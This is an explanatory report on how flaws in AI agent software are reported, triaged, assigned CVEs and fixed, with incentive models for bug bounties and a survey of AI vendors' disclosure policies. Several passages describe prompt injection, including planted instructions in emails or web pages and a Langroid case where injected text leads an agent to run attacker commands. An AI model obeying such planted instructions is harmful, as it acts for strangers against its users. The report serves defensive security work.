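# Incentives and bottlenecks in the public disclosure of vulnerabilities in AI agent software

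## How a flaw in agent software gets from its finder to a fix

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit to read, change or disable something they shouldn't be able to reach. Vulnerability disclosure is the process of telling the people who can fix the flaw and, eventually, the people who use the software. Usually the finder tells the maintainer or vendor privately first, and publishes only once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the agreed period of secrecy is called the embargo.

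Agent software lets a language model act through tools, for instance by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Frameworks such as LangChain and Langroid are libraries for building agents. Tool servers give a model access to a particular service or function, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and tools. Coding assistants read and change a programmer's files. Hosted assistants run on a vendor's computers, and people use them through a browser or an app. Some products combine several of these functions, among them OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own machines.

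Many people, some of them volunteers, handle a report of a flaw in agent software, and they mostly do not work for one another. Money, credit and deadlines give them reasons to act on it, but it can stall at any stage.

### Three kinds of flaw

Ordinary coding errors are the easiest flaws to repair. If a tool server runs commands for anyone who connects, without a login check, a programmer adds the check, and the new version fixes the problem for every user who installs it. Most flaws in the public record are of this kind. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security notices from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language-model components. The notices came from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Code injection was the most frequent weakness, with 24 cases, and missing authentication stood out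 more in the 100 notices they read closely. They found no coding weakness unique to language models.

Other flaws come from a design that trusts the wrong input. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes how versions of OpenClaw before 2026.1.29 took the address of a gateway server from a link and connected to it without asking the user. The software treated a link, which anyone can send, as if the user had typed the address. Langroid had a related flaw. An attacker could steer its agent into writing a malicious expression, which could run the attacker's commands when the program evaluated it. Whoever fixes such a flaw has to decide which inputs the program may act on, and risks breaking features that relied on the old behavior.

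In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested automated repair on 41 flaws that an attacker can exploit only when a language model is involved. They used 20 combinations of repair program and model. The success rate was on average 10.8% lower than for conventional flaws. Of the patches, 72.3% passed only the security tests or only the functional tests, meaning they either broke the feature or left the flaw exploitable. The experiment did not test human maintainers, who may do better.

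Prompt injection is a weakness of the model itself. An attacker places instructions where a model will read them, such as in an email or a web page, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep data and commands apart inside the database engine. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text before it. David C therefore doubts that developers will ever fully rule out prompt injection. He advises them to limit the damage, for example by giving a model that reads a stranger's email no more privileges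 than the stranger would have. No single code change resolves a report of prompt injection, and vendors disagree about whether such a report describes a vulnerability.

The three kinds overlap, so counts are hard to interpret. In the Langroid case, a prompt injection can supply the malicious text, and misplaced trust in the model's output lets it run. The maintainer can fix the misplaced trust, but the model's weakness remains. Ma and colleagues drew their 41 flaws from 2,888 in 230 open-source components, or about 1.4%. The components include general machine-learning libraries such as Hugging Face Transformers, so the share in agent software alone may well be higher. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions and 180 security issues on GitHub, attributes OpenClaw's problems to recurring failures at trust boundaries rather than isolated bugs.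 This is consistent with Shifat and colleagues' observation that the standard labels on a notice record the coding error but omit the attacker's route through the model. When they reclassified their 100 notices to include that route, 20% involved a model with too much freedom to act and 18% involved prompt injection.

### From finding to release

Anyone may search open-source code for flaws. Some projects and vendors run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports the recipient confirms as security vulnerabilities. Where no bounty exists, GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* advises finders not to expect payment, and their main reward is public credit.

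*Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,086 credits for reporting a flaw and 602 for developing a fix in advisories up to August 2025. The median reporter had 16 GitHub followers, and the median fix developer had 93.5. Followers are a rough measure of standing, and maintainers may not credit themselves, but the pattern makes sense because a stranger can report a flaw, while a change to security-critical code needs someone the project trusts. The number of reports can therefore grow much faster than the number of fixes.

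The finder then has to contact the project's maintainers. In GitHub's *Private vulnerability reporting now generally available* (2023), the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh named this first contact as one of a finder's biggest struggles. GitHub's private vulnerability reporting form sends the report straight to the maintainers if the project has switched it on. According to GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*, the form requires by default a summary, details, a statement of impact and a proof of concept, which is a demonstration that the attack works. An optional box lets the finder declare AI assistance. A finder can normally send 25 reports in 24 hours, at most five of them to one project, and a project accepts ten from all finders combined unless its maintainers change the limit.

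Administrators may miss a delivered report because, according to GitHub's *Configuring private vulnerability reporting for a repository*, they are notified only if their own settings allow it. If a project has neither a private reporting form nor a security policy, GitHub suggests that the finder publicly ask for a contact without giving any details of the flaw.

The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a report is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. According to GitHub's *Managing privately reported security vulnerabilities*, the maintainer can accept the report as a draft notice, ask for more information or close it. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other open-source infrastructure, estimates that evaluating one report can take hours to days, and adds that maintainers often do this in their spare time. A bounty goes to the finder, so a volunteer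 may earn nothing for triage. The maintainer has to reproduce the attack and compare it with the project's threat model, a statement of the attacks the software should resist. If an attack works only for someone who already has full control of the machine, there is usually nothing to fix.

GitHub offers a temporary private fork, a hidden copy of the code where the finder can help with the fix. Only the maintainer can merge the fix into the real project. CNCF recommends that the person who owns the affected code also be responsible for repairing it, which is sensible but makes the speed of the fix depend on one person's free time. The notice may credit that person as a remediation developer, but they are paid only if an employer allows time for the work.

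The maintainer's release lets users download the repaired version. In open-source software, it also in effect makes the flaw public, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Segal and colleagues describe what follows as a race between attackers who build exploits from the patch and security teams who review the notice.

### From the advisory to the user's computer

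A repository advisory is a security notice that maintainers publish on their project's GitHub page. It lists the affected versions and the fixed version, and credits the people involved. Writing one is extra work for maintainers, and some skip it. GitHub reports that it is not uncommon for projects to fix a recognised vulnerability without marking the release as a security fix. GitHub's *Repository security advisories* also urges maintainers to name a fixed version, because users otherwise receive a warning without a safe version to install.

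The maintainer can request a CVE, a public identifier for one vulnerability, at the same time. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* dates the CVE programme to 1999; the MITRE corporation maintains it with sponsorship from the US government. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which include vendors, bounty providers and GitHub, assign the identifiers. GitHub usually reviews a request within 72 hours. CNA staff do this work as part of their jobs, and the finder gains a number to cite.

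The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first right to assign a CVE identifier to the authority with the most appropriate scope, often the product's vendor. If that authority declines, or does not reply within 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, a supervising body in the programme takes over the decision. An authority that publicly discloses a CVE it has assigned must publish the full record within 72 hours of the disclosure. Authorities may not decide on a request solely on the basis of the type of technology, including AI.

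A bare CVE record may contain little about severity. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs, typically lists a new CVE within an hour. NIST's analysts can then add a severity score, the type of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products, which security tools compare with the software a company has installed. Until April 2026 NIST aimed to add these details to every CVE. It now does so only for CVEs that meet its priority criteria and lists the rest without scheduling this work (NIST, 2026). Priority goes to flaws already under attack, software in federal use and critical software, a category that covers programs with privileged access to networks or computing resources. Much agent software would fit the description of critical software as written.

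A repository advisory can trigger automatic alerts without passing through the NVD. Dependabot, a GitHub tool, warns projects that depend on a flawed package. GitHub's *Global security advisories* states that Dependabot sends no alerts for unreviewed advisories, so GitHub's staff must first check each advisory and match it to a package. According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), reviewing a complete advisory takes a few minutes. If the advisory omits the affected versions or names a package that exists in several registries, a reviewer has to reconstruct the facts from code and release history. GitHub's documentation allows up to 72 hours for the whole process, but in spring 2026 some reviews took several weeks because of the volume of reports.

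Users have to install the fix themselves, and nobody pays or credits them for doing so. A company that has built a product on an agent framework must update the framework, then test and release its own product again before its customers are safe. The longer it has put off earlier updates, the more code changes at once and the riskier the update becomes.

### An invented report, day by day

In this invented case, a small open-source tool server lets a language model read and edit a company's notes but has no login check.

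| Date in 2026 | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Finding | A finder notices that the server runs commands without a login |
| 3 June | Private report | The finder sends a report through GitHub's form |
| 9 June | Triage begins | The maintainer replies for the first time |
| 11 June | Triage ends | The maintainer reproduces the attack, accepts the report and requests a CVE |
| 15 June | Fix | The maintainer finishes the login check in a private fork |
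| 16 June | Release | The maintainer publishes the repaired version |
| 23 June | Advisory | The maintainer publishes the repository advisory |
| 24 June | CVE | GitHub publishes the CVE record |
| 24 June | Enrichment | NIST lists the CVE in the NVD but schedules no enrichment |
| 14 July | Automatic alert | GitHub completes its review, and Dependabot warns users |
| 20 July | Installation | The company installs the repaired version |

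The time to first response, from the private report to the maintainer's first reply, was six days in this case. The time to fix, from the private report to the release of a repaired version, was 13 days. It would be 12 days if counted only to the finished code, so figures for this delay are comparable only if they end at the same event. The review lag, from the advisory's first publication at its source to GitHub's review, was 21 days. Segal and colleagues also measure the time from patch to review, which was 28 days in this case.

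In the widest sense, the company was exposed from the day it installed the server, since somebody else could have found the same flaw at any time. In a narrower sense, it was exposed from when outsiders could learn of the flaw from the public fix until it installed that fix. This period lasted 34 days, from 16 June to 20 July. The maintainer took seven days to publish the advisory, the advisory then awaited review for 21, and the company took the last six to install the update.

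If the maintainer had written the fix in a single day, the company would have been safe sooner, but it would still have waited 34 days after the release. An advisory on the day of release and a review three days later would have cut that wait to nine days. A user who followed the project's own page could have upgraded on 16 June, but the company relied on automatic alerts and did not learn of the fixed version until the middle of July.

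### Hosted assistants

The vendor of a hosted assistant runs the program on its own servers. When the vendor fixes a flaw there, every user gets the fix without needing an alert or installing an update. This also means the vendor can fix a flaw without telling anyone.

The CVE Program's rules require the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" on records that concern only fully hosted products. They recommend, but do not require, that an authority disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires others to act or assess their own risk. The rules leave the judgement of harm largely to the vendor. If an attacker copies a customer's data before the vendor silently fixes the flaw, the customer may never learn that there was something to investigate. The finder may receive a bounty but no public record of the work. Public vulnerability counts therefore probably cover open-source agent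 software much better than hosted assistants.

Some coding assistants run a program on the user's machine and a model on the vendor's servers. The vendor can change the server side at once, but fixing a flaw in the installed program requires a new release, which users must install themselves unless the program updates automatically.

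## 2008 to 2024: what research had shown about rewards, points and deadlines

Nearly all the research on what motivates people to report and fix flaws is older than agent software. It covers websites, commercial packages and ordinary open-source projects, so applying it to agent frameworks or tool servers takes some inference. Two short formulas can describe the underlying incentives and help identify which of the older findings apply to agent software.

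### The finder's choice and the project's cost

A finder who suspects a flaw has to decide whether a report is worth the trouble. Let *p* be the chance that the recipient confirms the report as valid, *B* the reward for a valid report, *R* the value to the finder of the points and credit that the report is likely to bring, and *c* the cost of writing it, including any checking. The finder gains by reporting if

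*pB* + *R* > *c*

If triage takes *t* hours per report and a share *p* of the reports are valid, the project spends *t*/*p* hours on triage for each valid report. The finder's formula does not include *t* because someone else does the triage, so a finder who thinks only of the reward has no reason to limit the time it takes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme pays a bounty *B* of $500 for a valid report. The finder values an hour at $40 and needs five hours to write a report, so the cost *c* is $200. Ignoring points and credit, a well-grounded suspicion with a 50% chance *p* of being valid is worth $250 on average, so the finder reports it. A guess with a 5% chance is worth $25, so the finder drops it. The finder breaks even when *p* equals *c*/*B*, here 40%, and suspicions weaker than that never reach the project.

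If a language model writes the report, *c* falls to $1 and the dividing line drops to 0.2%, so the guess becomes worth submitting.

| | Good grounds, slow writing | Guess, slow writing | Guess, fast writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being valid (*p*) | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of writing (*c*) | $200 | $200 | $1 |
| Average reward (*pB*) | $250 | $25 | $25 |
| Does the finder send it? | Yes | No | Yes |
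| Triage hours per valid report (*t*/*p*) | 4 | none sent | 40 |

A finder with a hundred different guesses can send them all for $100 and expect five bounties worth $2,500 in total. The project spends 200 hours, or five full working weeks, to learn of five flaws. Any number of people can do this at once. Careful finders may work as before, but their reports now wait in the same queue as the guesses.

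Cutting the bounty does not help much. At $100 per valid report, a guess with a 5% chance of being valid still earns $5 on average for $1 of effort, while a careful finder, who spends $200, gives up. A lower reward therefore discourages careful reports before it discourages guesses. Ending the bounty still leaves *R*, the value of public credit. If that credit is worth $50 to a student looking for a first job, a 5% chance of it is worth $2.50, still more than the $1 of effort. Projects that pay nothing can be flooded with guesses too, though the incentive is weaker. Curl, an open-source file-transfer tool, ended its bounty in early 2026 over invalid machine-written reports.

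The formula assumes that finders know *p*. A beginner who trusts a scanner or a chatbot may estimate *p* at 90% when it is 5%, and would then send the report even at $200. Such mistakes happened before reports became easy to write, but easier writing makes them more frequent.

### Why finders skip the checking

A finder can raise *p* by checking a suspicion before reporting it. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, asked when a finder would bother. In their model the finder spends *s* hours searching and *v* hours checking. Searching turns up *D*(*s*) suspected flaws, of which a share *φ* are real. Each hour is worth *W* to the finder elsewhere. The finder's gain is

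*B* · *φ* · *D*(*s*) − *W* · (*s* + *v*)

In this model, checking takes the finder's time and removes only reports that would have earned nothing anyway, so the finder's best choice is not to check. The finder reports every suspected flaw and keeps searching until the expected bounty from another hour only equals what that hour is worth elsewhere. The project has to process all the reports, both real and false.

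Sending a report is free in this model, so it is an early description of the case where *c* is close to zero. The assumption was plausible in 2016. Laszka and colleagues describe finders who submitted the output of automated scanners without filtering out the false alarms, because filtering took effort. They also cite the share of invalid submissions on the two big bounty platforms, which was 34.5% for Bugcrowd's public programmes between January 2013 and June 2015, and 54% for HackerOne before it took measures in 2015.

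One study compared three ways to reduce invalid reports. A project can accept reports only from finders whose past reports were accurate enough, or it can cap how many reports each finder sends in a given period. The third option, which the study proposed, is to raise the bounty for valid reports and deduct something for each invalid one.

An accuracy threshold can require a lot of checking. Suppose a finder has 100 suspicions, of which 20 are real, and the project requires half of all reports to be valid. By the formula of Laszka and colleagues, the finder has to check 75 of them, which on average confirms 15 and eliminates 60. The finder then submits the 15 along with the 25 unchecked ones, five of which are real, so 20 of the 40 reports are valid.

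The three researchers compared the remedies by running the model with assumed values. A valid report was worth ten times the cost of processing a report, and one in five suspected vulnerabilities was real. They first made all finders equally skilled at checking, then added a second group that was much worse at it. The table shows the largest improvement each remedy made to the organisation's net benefit.

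| Remedy | Finders equally good at checking | Finders of mixed ability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Cap on the number of reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The deduction worked best with a mix of finders because each could choose how much to check. If the organisation set the cap even slightly too low, finders stopped searching, and the organisation could end up worse off than with no remedy. GitHub's daily limit on private reports is a cap of this kind, but few careful finders would ever reach it.

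These percentages depend on the assumed values and do not predict results for any real programme. The result about checking depends less on those values because it follows from how the payment is structured. By the same formulas, an organisation loses money by running an open programme, even if it pays no bounties, when a valid report is worth ten times the cost of processing a report and fewer than one in ten reports is valid.

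In the model, low bounties make every remedy risky because finders may leave rather than check their reports. An unfunded open-source project can hardly use the deduction, since it makes no payment to deduct from. An older proposal by the security researcher Stuart Schechter would have made finders pay for the processing of their reports. Laszka and colleagues reject it because it would keep many finders from reporting.

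### Reputation points

HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation* reported that on average 19% of reports on the company's platform were valid, compared with 4.6% at Facebook's own programme. If each report took two hours to triage, that would mean about 11 hours of triage per valid report on HackerOne and 43 at Facebook. HackerOne's points scheme gives finders something to lose when they send a bad report, which money alone does not.

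A new profile starts with 100 points and cannot fall below zero. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, the outcome of each report changes the score as follows:

| How the programme closes the report | Points |
|---|---|
| Accepted at triage, or resolved | +7 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report, sent before that report became public | +2 |
| Informative (accurate, perhaps, but needing no fix) | 0 |
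| Withdrawn by the finder as not applicable | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report, sent after that report became public | −5 |
| Duplicate of a report that was not applicable | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

The finder loses the seven points if the report later ends in any state other than resolved. A duplicate earns nothing if it arrives after the programme has resolved the original. A bounty adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with that programme's average. High scorers can receive invitations to private programmes, where fewer people compete for the same flaws.

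Without a bounty, a finder gains points on average only if more than five in twelve reports (about 42%) are valid. Even the smallest bounty lowers that threshold to 23%, because a valid report then brings 17 points. The 5% guess from the earlier example loses 4.4 points on average if it brings no bounty points. That loss outweighs the $24 the guess earns only if the finder values each point at more than about $5.50. A professional whose income depends on private invitations may well value points that highly, but somebody trying the platform for a weekend almost certainly doesn't.

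A total score also favours people who send a lot of reports, so HackerOne publishes a second measure, Signal. Its *Signal & Impact* page defines Signal as average reputation per report, on a scale from −10 to 7. Signal leaves out bounty points, and HackerOne calculates it only once a finder has more than three closed reports. Duplicates, informative reports and reports that finders close themselves do not count.

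A programme can require finders to have a minimum Signal, based on the last 365 days, which is the accuracy threshold of the Laszka model expressed in points. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* gives the range as −1.0 to 7.0 and calls 0.0 the long-standing default. It recommends 1.0 to new programmes and to teams that want fewer reports, and warns that only a minority of active finders score above 3.0. If a finder's counted reports are all either resolved or not applicable, a Signal of 0.0 means that about 42% were valid, 1.0 means that half were, and 3.0 means that two thirds were.

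Finders below a programme's minimum can still submit three trial reports in total across all the programmes whose minimum they miss. According to HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions*, any report that a programme accepts at triage or resolves restores all three. A duplicate of an accepted report that was not yet public restores one. Otherwise, the finder waits up to 90 days after the third trial report. Under the previous rule, finders regained one report every 30 days regardless of quality, so the new rule is stricter with people who find nothing.

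HackerOne's early figures suggest that points had a moderate effect. In HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs*, the best category, "clear signal", rose from 14% to 20% of reports when the company introduced reputation, and to 23% when it added rate limits. The second category, "nominal signal", rose from 33% to 41% and stayed there. The share of reports in neither category therefore fell from 53% to 36%. These are before-and-after figures from the company that sells the service, with no comparison group, and finders may have improved for other reasons. Laszka and colleagues quote a later HackerOne figure of around 25% invalid reports after the company introduced Signal minimums, which HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* announced in 2016.

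In the same early data, the top tenth of finders by reputation found 80% of the valid flaws, and the bottom half sent nearly 60% of the invalid reports. A programme with a minimum strict enough to admit only the top tenth would avoid most of the invalid reports but lose a fifth of the valid flaws. That fifth may include flaws the top finders would miss. In an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues, summarised by Laszka and colleagues, none of 30 reviewers found all seven flaws in a small web application, but a random half of them together had about a 95% chance of finding all seven.

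### What a new account gets around

A finder can escape a points penalty by opening a new account. If the old account's score has fallen to zero, the new one starts 100 points higher, and the finder loses only a bad record. All three remedies in the Laszka model have the same weakness, because each requires the organisation to recognise a returning finder.

Trial reports limit the damage somewhat. A finder who sends guesses that each have a 5% chance of success gets three tries per account, with a 14% chance that at least one succeeds and restores the allowance. If none does, the finder has to wait up to 90 days to send more from that account. Sending a hundred guesses at once would take about 34 accounts. Each set of three earns $72 on average after writing costs, so opening another account is worthwhile if the finder values the money and trouble it takes at less than $72.

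Identity checks make it harder to start again with a new account. HackerOne requires them for every programme that pays bounties, though the requirement does not specify whether one person may verify several accounts. HackerOne does not require identity checks or apply the 90-day pause for programmes that take reports without paying. Points therefore give the least protection to unpaid programmes, the only kind many open-source projects can afford.

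It is also unclear how a minimum Signal applies to new accounts. A finder has no Signal until more than three of their reports have been closed. The Node.js project, which maintains a widely used open-source program for running JavaScript outside the browser, set a minimum of 1.0 after receiving more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January. In its announcement, the project promises newer researchers "a limited number of submissions", but also lists new researchers among those who can continue as usual. If new accounts are unrestricted at first, their owners could send dozens of reports before a busy team closes the first four.

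Node.js lets finders below the minimum contact its security team through a chat channel, so an honest newcomer with a real flaw to report doesn't have to wait 90 days. This also gives the volunteers a second queue, which has no points or limits.

Points therefore do little to deter a determined stranger. They work better for sorting, since a team with 50 reports and time for ten can start with the finders who were right before. That may be enough when most invalid reports come from people with a record, but it is less useful for a new agent project. According to Maillart and colleagues, whom Laszka and colleagues cite, finders tend to move to newly launched programmes, where flaws are easier to find, so such a project may attract many reports at once from people it has never dealt with.

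### Deadlines and the speed of patches

Rewards and points motivate finders, but vendors also need a reason to fix flaws, and the oldest is the threat of publication. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this threat as a game between a vendor and a public body, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a clearing house for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University. The public body chooses how long to keep the flaw secret, called the protected period. The vendor, knowing this period, chooses when to release a patch.

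Left alone, a vendor typically releases a patch later than would be best for society, because it bears only part of its customers' losses from attacks. Suppose that finishing a patch one week sooner would cost the vendor $10,000 and save its customers $30,000 in losses. The vendor bears only $6,000 of those losses, through lost sales and complaints, so it waits, although society would gain $20,000 from the earlier patch. Publishing the vulnerability makes attacks more likely and customers angrier. If that raises the vendor's share to $15,000, finishing sooner becomes worthwhile for the vendor.

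In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, the best protected period is shorter than the vendor would like but usually not zero, because immediate publication would tell attackers about a flaw before anyone could install a fix. Vendors often object that a short deadline produces careless patches, but the researchers found that a longer protected period does not always lead to a better patch.

In a further version of the model, some users have a work-around, a way to protect themselves without a patch. This makes publication more useful, and the public body can shorten the period. But users without a work-around may then suffer more attacks, and in some cases the total loss rises. Agent software would often fit this version. A company can switch off a risky tool or withdraw an agent's access to email if someone there reads the notice and knows how the agent works. People who installed an assistant at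 home are less likely to take either step.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. If a vendor had a steady 1% chance of releasing the patch each day, the average wait would be 100 days. Raising that chance to 2.5% would cut the average wait to 40 days.

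Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Vendors responded more slowly when the disclosure did not come from CERT/CC, which suggests that it matters who publishes. A well-known public body can draw attention from customers and the press that an unknown finder cannot.

The estimate covers only the effect of publication itself. A vendor who hurries to finish a patch the day before a deadline counts as having patched without disclosure, so the estimate may understate the effect of deadlines. But it could overstate the effect if finders tended to publish flaws that were easy to fix. The records come from an era of packaged software, when a typical vendor had paid staff it could reassign.

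A volunteer maintainer who can give one day a week to security and needs three days for each fix can finish four fixes in 90 days. If 30 valid reports arrive at once, each with a 90-day deadline, 26 of them will become public without a patch. The deadlines may change which four get fixed, and they may persuade an employer to lend a colleague, but they do not give the maintainer more time. The 2008 model assumes that a vendor can buy a faster patch, which is doubtful for many agent projects.

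Secrecy also protects users only until someone else finds the flaw. According to Laszka and colleagues, Andy Ozment found that independent rediscovery was common in the history of the OpenBSD operating system. More frequent rediscovery weakens the case for long periods of secrecy, a point that became central to the arguments over embargoes in 2026.

### huntr and the maintainers who used it

Most bounty programmes belong to companies that can pay for flaws in their own products. huntr itself paid people who found security flaws in projects on GitHub, so a project with no budget could still attract finders. At first it covered any open-source project. Protect AI, which sells security for machine-learning systems, bought huntr in mid-2023, and since 30 November 2023 the platform has accepted only AI and machine-learning projects.

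Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...*, asked maintainers what dealing with bug bounty reports was like. On huntr, a bug bounty platform, finders report flaws privately. The maintainer judges the report, can change its severity and publishes it after the fix. Finders earn points for valid reports, and the first finder to submit a valid report of a flaw gets the bounty.

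Under this arrangement, huntr pays *B*, the finder bears *c*, and the maintainer spends *t*. A company that runs its own bounty can lower the reward when triage becomes too expensive. Maintainers on huntr had less control because they didn't fund the rewards. One of them worried that finders had come to expect payment even for flaws they reported by email.

Paying only the first reporter also discourages finders from checking their findings. A finder who spends an extra day on a proof of concept may lose the whole reward to someone who sends a rough note first. One maintainer described a case in which the second report of a flaw was much better, with code and screenshots, but the money had to go to the first reporter.

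Between January and May 2024, Ayala and colleagues ran two surveys and a set of interviews. The first survey asked 51 maintainers who had confirmed flaws through huntr to list benefits, difficulties and features, and the researchers grouped the answers into 40 items. In the second, 90 maintainers, some from projects that used HackerOne or other bounty programmes, rated the importance of each item. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from the first survey. Because huntr had served all kinds of projects until late 2023, most of this evidence concerns ordinary open-source software.

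The ratings produced a weight for each item. The probability that a maintainer considers one item more important than another is the first item's weight divided by the sum of both weights. The difficulty with the highest weight, 0.141, was that finders care about money or CVEs rather than the security of the software. Pressure to review quickly came next at 0.113, so a maintainer would rank the finders' motives above time pressure about 55% of the time. They would rank those motives above duplicate reports, which had a weight of 0.043, 77% of the time.

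| | Highest ranked | Lowest ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulties | Finders' focus on money or CVEs; pressure to review; creating tests for a fix | Lack of communication with finders; duplicate reports |
| Features that helped | Points for valid reports; help with calculating severity | Linking reports to automated build tools; help with creating CVEs |
| Features they wanted | Help from security experts or other maintainers; more ways to rate finders | Scheduling the date of publication |

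Low-quality reports and spam were the most commonly listed difficulty, named by 22 of the 51 people, but they ranked only fifth in the second survey. Review time ranked ninth of twelve. These rankings seem odd if triage is the bottleneck, but the median participant in the first survey had reviewed only two bounty reports. At that volume, invalid reports are irritating but manageable. Ayala and colleagues also recruited people whose projects had confirmed at least one flaw or taken part in a bounty programme, so maintainers who received nothing but junk and gave up are probably missing.

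In the interviews, one maintainer wondered whether a finder who got no prompt answer might publish the flaw or exploit it. Three of the 17 interviewees had seen a flaw disclosed without their approval. In one case, the steps for the attack came out on the same day as the patch, a day before the Christmas holidays. A deadline that seems like useful pressure in the 2008 model can feel like a threat to someone who works on the software at weekends. Even so, 14 of the 17 viewed disclosure positively, and private reporting was the highest-ranked benefit in the survey.

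Maintainers and finders often disagreed about severity. Eleven interviewees had received reports that overstated it, and seven described attacks that only an administrator could carry out. One said that finders would choose the maximum on every scale to see whether it would be accepted. The finder's formula predicts this behavior if the reward grows with severity and exaggeration carries no penalty. The exaggeration also explains why maintainers valued help with severity scores, since 62 of the 90 had no security background.

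Maintainers ranked points as the most helpful feature, but this does not show that points improved the reports. The same maintainers wanted better ways to rate finders and larger financial incentives, including rewards for fixes. Sixty of the 90 had no sponsorship or public funding for their projects.

Help with creating CVEs ranked second to last among the features that had helped, even though seven interviewees called it essential and six found the CVE process complicated. The low rank in the survey only means that other features mattered more. Still, one maintainer called CVEs a "very weird incentive" and cared only about solving the problem, and 12 of the 17 were largely unfamiliar with how the process works. A CVE mainly serves the finder and the companies that use the software. The maintainer has already fixed the flaw and gets little from the extra paperwork.

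## 2023 to spring 2026: AI vendors decide which agent flaws count

People who report flaws in ordinary open-source software often argue with its maintainers about how severe a flaw is. With agent software, they also argue about whether there is anything to fix, because the program may be working as designed but following a stranger's instructions.

This argument dates back to the first CVEs for language-model tools. CVE-2023-29374, added to the CVE list in April 2023, covers a LangChain component that answered mathematical questions by having a model write a short Python program and then running it. Anyone who could influence the question could make the component run other code. The maintainers replaced the Python step with a library that only evaluates arithmetic, so the component could still answer mathematical questions.

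Other LangChain components existed to run whatever code or database query a model wrote, so a calculator could not replace them. In mid-2023 the maintainers moved several of these into a separate package labelled experimental. Developers could still install them, but had to choose the risk deliberately. Substituting a calculator had removed a flaw, while moving components to the experimental package mostly shifted responsibility for the flaw to developers. AI vendors have used both approaches ever since.

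### What the policies of 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how AI companies say they handle reports of flaws. They took 264 vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for a way to report a flaw to each one. They checked bounty platforms, search engines, the companies' own sites and security.txt files, which list a site's security contacts. They then sorted the policies by content and used archived copies to track changes since 2018.

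About 64% of the vendors had a reporting channel. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports under published rules without paying, and 21 companies gave only a contact address or something similar. The researchers could find no channel for the other 96 vendors, and someone trying to report a flaw probably could not have found one either. Of the companies that build models, 8% lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science and machine learning platforms.

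Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The table shows how often those policies placed some common types in or out of scope.

| Type of report | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
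| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

At most 14 of the 264 vendors had stated any position on prompt injection, so the ten-to-four split in favor of accepting it does not show that acceptance is widespread.

Vendors accepted reports most readily when their policy described the damage, such as one customer reading another's data, and less readily when the policy named a technique or an embarrassing answer. The same attack can fit either description. If text on a web page makes an assistant send a customer's files to a stranger, a report of "unauthorised access to customer data" is probably more likely to be accepted than a report of "a jailbreak".

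The most common reason for an exclusion, given by eight vendors, was the lack of a demonstrable security impact. Seven said that the model was behaving as expected, five that such results could not be reproduced consistently, four that the risk was low and two that no patch was possible. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a good argument when users get a chatbot to swear at them, but it doesn't cover an agent that reads an email from a stranger and acts on it, because the attacker is then someone other than the user.

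Reproducibility also affects triage, since a model may respond differently to the same text each time. If an attack works three times in ten, a reviewer who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and needs nine tries for a 96% chance of seeing it work at least once. Reviewers who stop after the first failure will reject real flaws, but trying repeatedly means spending more time on every false report too.

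Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into proactive, silent and restrictive profiles. The proactive and restrictive profiles have subgroups that would look quite different to a finder.

| Profile | Vendors | What a finder meets | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive, active support | 9 | An invitation to report, with named products and examples | Google, Microsoft, Anthropic |
| Proactive, integrated | 29 | AI products or flaws added to a general list | Amazon, Apple, Nvidia |
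| Proactive, back channel | 8 | A separate form or address, without rewards | OpenAI, GitHub |
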